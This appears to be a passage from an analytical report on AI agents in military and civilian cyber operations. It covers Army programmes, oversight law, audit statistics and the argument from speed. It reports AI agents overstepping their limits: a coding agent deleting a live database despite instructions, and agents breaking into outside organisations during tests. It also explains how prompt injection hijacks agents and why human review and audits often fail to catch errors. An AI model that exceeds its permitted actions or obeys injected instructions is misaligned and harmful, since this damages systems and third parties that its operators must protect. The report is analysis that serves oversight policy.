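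The best response is to replace permanent actions with reversible ones wherever possible. Software can isolate a computer instead of wiping it, and suspend an account or quarantine a suspicious file instead of deleting it. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. The data was recovered from a saved copy. The platform's maker then separated live data from test data and improved its rollback, rather than relying on firmer instructions.

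This works for the wiped computer but not for the medication server, where an organisation has to compare the harm from isolating it with the harm from waiting. Waiting can also do permanent harm, since nobody can take back stolen files. If ransomware is about to reach the server at 3 a.m. and the envelope forbids isolating it, the hospital has in effect chosen to let the server be encrypted. That may be the right choice, for example if staff can't work safely without the server, but doctors and engineers should make it together in advance.

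### Wider envelopes and empty audits

Envelopes also tend to grow, because managers will want to give the software more authority after an attack it was not allowed to stop, while hardly anyone will propose reducing that authority after a quiet year. Ghanem himself recommends widening envelopes, rather than hurrying approvals, to handle larger volumes. He would have a named person take responsibility for each change and never let the software change its own limits.

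Requiring a named person to sign off on each extension is weak protection if everyone agrees that more automation is needed. SecODD's rule that software loses authority after failed rehearsals or repeated false alarms is better, because the envelope then shrinks without anyone having to argue for it. An expiry date on every extension would have the same effect. Widening an envelope can still be reasonable, for example by extending a type of isolation to more machines when two years of records show that it was almost never wrong.

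That argument depends on audits finding mistakes, and small samples find few. If 1% of automatic actions are wrong, an auditor who checks 50 of them has a 60% chance of finding no mistakes. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, the auditor would have to check about 300 actions and find no mistakes, which would take 25 hours at five minutes each. A monthly check of 50 actions may look diligent but reveal little, and an auditor who never finds a mistake will probably read less carefully over time.

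Ghanem suggests testing the reviewers by planting known faults and recording how many they catch, and by comparing how often they overrule the software with how often it is known to be wrong. A reviewer who never disagrees with software that errs 5% of the time is not really checking its decisions. He also wants reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the software's. The sample should favour alerts that the software closed as harmless, because a missed intruder doesn't prompt complaints the way losing access to a computer does.

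Requiring a person to approve every action in advance does not prevent careless review either. With thousands of alerts a day, reviewers start approving actions without properly checking them even sooner than they become careless about audits, and waiting for approval also delays the response.

### Keeping the ability to step in

If software handles the routine cases, analysts get less practice for the hard ones, as Bainbridge warned in 1983. An analyst who has not investigated an intrusion for a year may have the authority to override the software but not know whether to do so, and a two-minute override window would then help little.

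Ghanem proposes scheduling regular practice without the software and measuring how many planted faults people catch unaided. Conklin and colleagues build some practice into the work. Their software passes more cases to the technician when the watch is quiet, and sends some for human review regardless, so that the technician keeps checking.

Practice of this kind takes much less staff time than filling 16 seats. An hour a week for each of ten analysts adds up to ten hours, or a quarter of one full-time job. Nobody has shown that an hour is enough. New analysts would need much more because they are still building their skills, and a SOC may have to let them triage real alerts by hand for months even though the software is faster.

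## Whether machines should fight: military programmes, legal rules and arguments

Armed forces guard large networks around the clock and face the same choices about approval, rollback and night staffing as a hospital or a bank. They may also have orders to break into other people's networks. Most public information about their AI agents comes from the US Army, whose officers have discussed defensive agents at conferences all year but said much less about offensive ones.

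### Task Force Lexington

US Army Cyber Command runs the Army's defensive and offensive cyber operations. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a group of eight to ten soldiers and civilians who build and train AI agents. By August the command had 17 "agentic mission elements", or agent-run units, and its agents were searching the Defense Department's network for intruders every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026). Other agents simulate attacks in security tests.

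The task force trains each agent for a job that people in the command already do, such as the host analyst's job of examining individual computers for signs of intrusion. *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026), from AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, describes how an agent learns its role and carries out a mission while a person watches. If it makes a mistake, staff teach it the right way and it retrains. The first agents took about 45 days. The command's earlier plan, described in the U.S. Army's *Forging the Future*, had allowed until 2033 for semi-autonomous agents.

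Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, says the agents train to the same standard as people. That is a sensible start, but passing is weaker evidence of competence for an agent than for a soldier. The test can assume a soldier's common sense, so an agent may pass and then misread something no soldier would. If several units run copies of the same agent, the copies will also share the same blind spots.

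*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that by October the task force had planned an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. New agents work in a sandbox (an isolated test network) before they enter the Army's part of the real network. Eubank said the command bases its guardrails on what human operators have learned, then looks for ways to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". He said none of the agents had "strayed" so far. This is mildly reassuring, but the agents had existed for only about six months and had few permissions to misuse.

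Eubank also said in August, "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf." *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board inside the command decides which routine tasks an agent may do unsupervised. Eubank said that, for now, all the work has a human in the loop.

He may be using the phrase loosely. In August he had described people as "in and on the loop", and Ceder reports that each team of agents checks in with its human team daily. Unless people also approve each action as it comes up, they are auditing the agents' actions after the fact.

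The agents work so fast that the command will probably end up auditing samples of their output rather than checking all of it. Eubank said an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, or about 130 working days. If checking the work takes a tenth as long as doing it, one person would need 13 days to check two days of an agent's output, so each agent would keep six or seven reviewers busy.

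### A wargame with fourteen companies

On 27 April 2026 the U.S. Army invited executives from 14 technology companies to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise. The companies included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Amazon Web Services. The Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes the scenario as a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an opponent uses AI to attack Army networks continuously and adapts faster than human defenders can respond.

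Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* explains that the exercise resembled a seminar, in which each executive suggested how to respond and officers asked questions. It did not test whether AI agents would win such a fight. The scenario also assumed that people would be too slow. Most of the executives came from companies that sell automated defences or the models behind them, so they had a commercial reason not to question that assumption.

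Its main result was a suggestion by Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, that the Army might accept "a different risk appetite" during a conflict than in peacetime. Eubank told his staff to work out a "risk acceptance continuum", which would presumably run from a person approving everything to an agent making high-stakes decisions alone.

War lowers the threshold for acting on an alert only if it increases the harm from missed attacks proportionally more than the harm from false alarms. The 9% threshold assumes that a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. War makes missed attacks more harmful, but it also makes false alarms more harmful, because disconnecting a supply server during a battle does more harm than disconnecting it in peacetime. If both kinds of harm grow tenfold, the threshold is still 9%.

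A better reason for more autonomy in wartime is the number of attacks. During a burst of alerts, no analyst is free and every approval takes longer. But an opponent who knows that the Army loosens its controls under heavy attack could stage one to get the Army's own agents to disconnect machines the Army needs. The Army would do better to decide in peacetime which actions agents may take without approval in an emergency, and to exclude those an enemy would want to trigger.

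### Project Griffin

The wargame led to Project Griffin, a pilot for agents that read the Army's network sensors and respond to attacks. The Army received over 100 proposals, cut them to ten, and chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology. The awards are small for a military contract, totalling $2.6 million according to *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026).

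The Army's request to industry, which DefenseScoop summarised in August, closely resembles an action envelope. The agents may use the Army's existing tools to issue seven kinds of command, from temporary firewall blocks to patching flaws. Administrators set how confident an agent must be before it can take each level of response. The system must record every action, and a "master kill switch" must stop pending actions at the higher levels within seconds.

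A kill switch of this kind only helps with actions that are still pending. Once a firewall block has taken effect, staff need the undo function that the Army also asked for. Undoing a block is easy, but undoing a patch that has crashed a server may be much harder, as it was with the faulty update that caused the CrowdStrike outage.

AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* quotes Pugh as saying that the agents would respond "in conjunction with a human operator, or perhaps in the future even autonomously". He acknowledged that this raises policy and legal questions.

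Army officials also worry that intruders will attack the agents. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, explains one way to do this. A language model receives its orders and the material it is working on as a single stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. An intruder can therefore hide instructions in a file or a log entry and wait for the agent to read them, a technique called prompt injection. The paper cites a 2025 study that got past 12 published protections against prompt injection, with success rates above 90%. If this happens to a Griffin agent, the Army may lose some of its own services for a while. The problem is far bigger if an enemy can control an agent whose job is to damage other people's computers.

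### ECHOTRIBBLE

The Army is also developing agents for that job, under the code name ECHOTRIBBLE. Information about the programme comes partly from public records and partly from documents that Biddle (2026) reported on in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, an article in the online magazine The Intercept.

In *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, Stanciuc (2026) found an event page stating that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", including in air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. In an example from the Army's slides, the agent starts on a single laptop, explores the local network and makes copies of itself for three more machines: an iPad, a desktop Mac and a Windows PC.

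According to Biddle, a question-and-answer document for companies adds that the programme is "primarily focused" on offensive missions. Neutralising a target could mean disabling it temporarily or permanently, or deleting something from it.

Companies submitted 65 white papers. Five companies gave presentations in early October, and on 8 October the Army and its partner organisation picked one, which they have not named. According to the slides, a prototype was due around 23 November, about six months into the work. But the contract was still to come in October, so six months of work would more plausibly end in spring 2027.

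The air-gap requirement largely determines how much oversight is possible, so "minimal human oversight" partly reflects where the agent has to work. If it is inside a network with no outside connection, nobody at Army Cyber Command can approve its next step, watch it or switch it off. People can limit it only beforehand, by deciding where it may go and what it may do there.

It is less clear that the technology is ready. Dotterrer and colleagues judged that agents could not yet keep up a coherent attack over many stages. That judgement is now largely out of date, because in AISI's December results OpenAI's newest models repeatedly took over a hardened but unattended network. Their other doubt remains. No benchmark tests whether an agent can judge, as military hackers constantly must, if a target is worth the risk of being identified or of revealing a secret tool to the enemy.

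### What Cyber Command rules out

US Cyber Command, which directs cyber operations across all the armed services, requested $5 million for AI for Cyber Operations in the 2026 fiscal year and $138 million for 2027, according to *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026). The stated reason in the budget documents is the need to respond to threats faster than human operators can. These figures are requests and don't show what the command already has. One official told Matishak that AI projects were scattered across the organisation and that everyone was doing their own "home brew" thing.

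In April, Cyber Command's first chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, rejected full autonomy. "We would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool", he said in an interview for *Cyber Command's AI plans stay immune to Pentagon politics* (Sabin, 2026). His remark was not a written rule, and he left the post in September.

Keeping a person in the loop is hard to reconcile with using an agent inside an air-gapped network, unless choosing the target and launching the agent is enough to count. Military usage allows this. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, describes guided missiles that fly to a target a person has selected as "human in the loop" weapons, although nobody approves anything after launch. But a missile makes few choices on the way, while an agent that spends three days in a network may choose dozens of machines to break into, so a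 person would have much less control over the agent under the same label.

Other countries publish less. Britain has a research programme called Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence. Frazer-Nash, a company involved in it, says in its *ARCD Newsletter* (2025) that the programme is needed because the Ministry of Defence cannot recruit enough human defenders to match the number and complexity of attacks. Most SOCs would recognise this argument, which is about staffing rather than speed. China's best-documented use of AI agents is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. There is little public evidence of other states' offensive agents, but that would be expected whether or not they had any.

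### A directive that leaves out cyberspace

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It does not ban weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, but senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

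The Pentagon's special checks on autonomous weapons don't cover ECHOTRIBBLE or other cyber agents, even though autonomous systems are easiest to build in software. The January 2023 text of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". People who launch such an agent must still follow other rules, including the law of armed conflict and whatever approval the military requires for a cyber operation.

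The text may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026). In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending and criticised the use of terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" as if they meant the same thing.

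Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum, asking how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version of the directive shortened testing or weakened human judgement over force. The pressure is towards more autonomy, and Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports that an internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines for establishing it. An update to the directive would be a good occasion to cover offensive cyber agents, while exempting software that acts only on the military's own machines.

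European law has a similar gap. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. These are good requirements for a machine defender, but Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

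Even civilian cyber defence probably falls outside Article 14 in most cases. Under the Act, AI is high-risk when it is a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as an electricity network, but the preamble excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from the definition of a safety component. A power company could therefore let an agent disconnect its computers without meeting the oversight requirements, unless the agent falls into another high-risk category.

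### What the law of war asks of software

The law of armed conflict applies during a war whatever weapons the sides use. Dotterrer and colleagues list four basic principles: distinction, proportionality, military necessity and the avoidance of unnecessary suffering. Distinction and proportionality are the hardest for software that attacks on its own to follow.

Distinction means attacking only military targets. Novotny told Sabin that the existing rules are enough, because a military that trains a model to hack a whole country knows beforehand about that country's hospitals and schools. A list of protected addresses would help, but addresses change, an army and a hospital may rent space on the same cloud server, and an agent moving between machines may have no sign of what a computer is for until it has broken in.

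Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose an agent could disable a radar for an hour by shutting down a power station. It might estimate fairly well how many homes would lose electricity. But the military value of an hour without radar depends on whether aircraft are about to fly past, which the commander knows and the agent may not. The commander could set a limit in advance, such as cutting power to no more than a thousand homes, but that limit is only right while the plan it was based on still holds.

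None of these principles requires a person to approve each action. Dotterrer and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI agents can act in the spirit of the law without a human in the loop, and point out that stress impairs human judgement too.

Software acting alone has also carried out a fairly careful attack. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that had no internet connection. It spread to around 100,000 computers but sabotaged industrial equipment only where the set-up matched the plant's, because people had specified the target precisely before releasing the worm. An ECHOTRIBBLE agent that has to identify its own targets would lack that safeguard.

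Most hostile cyber activity between states happens in peacetime, when the law of armed conflict does not apply. A state that suffers an unlawful cyber operation may take countermeasures, meaning acts that would normally be illegal, to make the responsible state stop. It may direct them only at that state, so if it blames the wrong one, its own response is unlawful.

Software can often tell within seconds which machine sent an attack. It takes much longer to learn who controls that machine, and longer still to establish that a government was behind the attack. The legality of a countermeasure depends on both facts, so launching one within seconds means guessing at them.

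### MonsterMind

In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked many of the NSA's secrets, told Wired magazine about a programme called MonsterMind. He said it would search internet traffic for the patterns of foreign cyberattacks, block the attacks automatically, and be able to strike back with no person involved. Snowden is the only source for this account, and the NSA would not discuss it. There is no public evidence that the agency ever used the programme to retaliate.

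Snowden objected that attackers disguise their location. He said someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States might then shoot back at a Russian hospital.

More accurate tracing would not solve this problem. Suppose an attacker takes over a hospital's server and sends the attack through it. Software that traces the traffic to the hospital is correct, because the hospital's server is sending it. If the software then disables the server, the hospital loses its records system, and the attacker routes the attack through another machine a few minutes later.

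Blocking the traffic, by contrast, works whoever is behind it. If the block turns out to be a mistake, the hospital cannot reach some American networks for an hour, and somebody can lift the block. So the two halves of MonsterMind deserve different verdicts, at least on safety. (Snowden also objected to the blocking half, because it would require the NSA to inspect practically all private communications entering the country.)

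Governments can deal with relays without attacking their owners. In January 2024 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted malware from hundreds of American home and office routers, which Chinese state hackers were using to hide their origin. A court had authorised the operation beforehand. It took far longer than seconds, but little suggests that the delay mattered, because the aim was to stop the hackers from using the routers as cover rather than to act faster than they did.

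### The argument from tempo

The most careful recent case for removing human approval is an essay that The Cipher Brief, a national security website, published in May 2026. Its argument has three premises:

1. Opponents may let their machines observe, decide and act without waiting for a person.
2. A side that still waits for human approval will then be far slower, and in some contests it will lose because of the wait.
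3. At such speeds the person cannot really check the machine's decision, so the approval adds delay without adding safety.

The essay concludes that commanders have two honest options when review has become a formality. They can slow the system down or narrow its task until a person can check it properly, or they can admit that it acts alone and design the controls for that. The essay does not conclude that machines should decide everything, and it says the evidence needed to trust most autonomous military systems doesn't exist yet.

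**Opponents will remove approval.** The essay gives no example of a state that has done so, and even the Chinese group in the campaign Anthropic disclosed kept people in charge of a few critical decisions. But the premise is plausible enough to plan for, because a country whose own army is asking for agents with minimal human oversight can hardly rule out that others are asking for the same.

Whether a rival state will have autonomous attackers hardly matters for defence, because a worm, or a criminal who moves beyond the first compromised machine in a few minutes, is already too fast for a human to approve each response. The question matters a good deal when a state is deciding whether to build an autonomous attacker, because the usual reason for building one is that the other side will have one, and each side can justify its own programme by pointing to the other's.

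An organisation containing an intruder on its own network will often act too late if its software must wait for a person's approval. But giving an analyst two minutes to cancel the software's action gives a typical criminal intruder little advantage, so the organisation can usually keep a person involved without waiting for approval.

The essay's evidence for this premise is weak. It relies on the Zero Day Clock, whose trend is largely due to missing late cases. Its main example is a patch waiting for human review, which is a poor example of approval for its own sake because organisations review patches partly to catch bad ones that would break things. Hutchins would add that good prevention stops many attacks before anyone has to approve anything.

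Delay usually does much less harm when a military wants to damage someone else's network than when it is defending its own. Striking back does not remove an intruder from the defender's computers, so the defender can cut the intruder off at once and take a week to decide whether to retaliate. Offensive operations also tend to need several months of preparation, so an hour for approval adds little delay.

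Attacking agents cannot always wait for human approval. In a war, the enemy's defenders may evict an agent within minutes, so one that needs permission for every step will fail more often. An agent in an air-gapped network cannot ask for permission at all. But a commander can try again after a failed operation, while a defender who is too slow may lose the network.

Autonomous attackers may appeal more as a way to make up for scarce skills and tools than for their speed. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* cites research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment on Russia's cyber operations in Ukraine. Those operations became noticeably cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion, as the Russians used up their prepared tools and fell back on more opportunistic methods. Russia was short of skilled hackers and stockpiled tools, and agents could relieve that shortage even if a person approved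 every target.

**Human approval protects nobody if the people approving can't judge what they approve.** The essay supports this with two real cases. +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israeli operators in Gaza, under pressure to strike quickly, approved targets from an AI system called Lavender without being able to verify them. The other case, which ProPublica reported in 2025, involved no AI. Microsoft employed engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems, and American "digital escorts" entered the engineers' changes, often without understanding them.

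Both cases show that human approval can be a formality, but neither shows that removing it would solve the problem. The escorts had enough time but not enough skill, so Microsoft could have hired more skilled ones. In Gaza, on this account, operators worked at that pace because they were under pressure, which their superiors could have eased. Slowing down, the essay's first option, was possible in both cases.

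The claim is also too strong as a general rule. In Bono's phishing trial, the agent misled analysts when it wrongly cleared an attack, but its false warnings had no clear effect. A person who approves actions mainly sees the warnings, so even a careless reviewer would probably stop some of an agent's mistakes.

Whether catching those few mistakes justifies the delay depends on how much harm they would do. A SOC may reasonably drop the approval step for laptop isolations and rely on rollback if reviewers miss half of the wrong ones anyway. But an hour's delay is justified if a reviewer stops even one in five mistaken attacks on foreign hospitals.

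### Telling a machine to neutralise threats

The machine learning researcher David Krueger, of the University of Montreal, told Biddle that it is "incredibly dangerous" to build autonomous AI systems with a mandate to neutralise threats. He noted that AI systems have already attacked computers they were not meant to target. Krueger also founded an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, so his criticism of ECHOTRIBBLE is unsurprising. But his evidence is good, as AI companies' own agents broke into outside organisations during tests in 2026.

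Those agents were not supposed to attack real organisations, whereas an ECHOTRIBBLE agent would have permission to do so from the start. If an ordinary office agent begins breaking into a server, an observer can tell from that alone that something has gone wrong. A military hacking agent is expected to break into servers, so the only warning sign is that the server belongs to the wrong people, and in many cases neither the agent nor its operators could quickly tell whose it was.

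Krueger's warning also applies to defensive agents, because Griffin's agents will have orders to deal with threats and will sometimes misidentify them. The damage is limited because they act through a fixed set of commands on the Army's own machines, where staff know the owners, keep backups and can undo most actions. The Army has none of these advantages on a foreign network, where it can't restore what an agent deleted or easily find out what depended on it.

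Escalation is another danger that mostly concerns attack, since disconnecting one's own computer gives an opponent nothing to retaliate for. According to Just Security, cyber operations between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation, partly because people ran them carefully and could pause or abort them. An autonomous operation that spreads too far might reach systems connected with nuclear weapons, and the other side might take this as preparation for a first strike. The article describes such outcomes as unlikely but very serious. Faster operations would also leave the two governments less time to explain themselves.

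The argument from speed therefore supports letting software contain intruders on the defender's own networks through actions that people can reverse. It gives little support to letting software choose foreign targets by itself, because delay usually does less harm there, a mistake hurts outsiders, and nobody can order the action reversed.

### Who answers for the agent

Official US policy leaves responsibility with "the human operator and the chain of command", not the software, according to a statement on the Defense Department's position quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The statement also claims that a human operator has always been in the loop under Directive 3000.09, which is odd because the directive defines weapons that can attack without further human intervention.

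The Cipher Brief objects that it makes little sense to blame an operator who could not have checked the decision. More of the responsibility should then fall on the developers, the testers and the commanders who decided what the system could do. This seems right, and the two positions are more compatible than the essay suggests, since commanders are part of the chain of command. But unless somebody records who granted each permission and on what evidence, the operator on duty will still get the blame.

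Just Security proposes that high-risk offensive operations by the most capable agents should require executive-branch authorisation and a written risk assessment, much as covert action does. It also proposes that states promise not to use such agents against nuclear command systems, and confirm that existing norms against attacking critical infrastructure apply to these agents. The authorisation rule is more useful than these commitments because it identifies who is responsible for the decision and adds little time to the months that such operations take to prepare.

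The promise about nuclear systems would be hard to keep, because an agent that chooses its own route may enter such a system without recognising it, and its operators may be out of contact when it does. It would be safer to confine each agent to networks that people have named in advance, and to have it shut itself down when it can no longer confirm that it is inside one of them.
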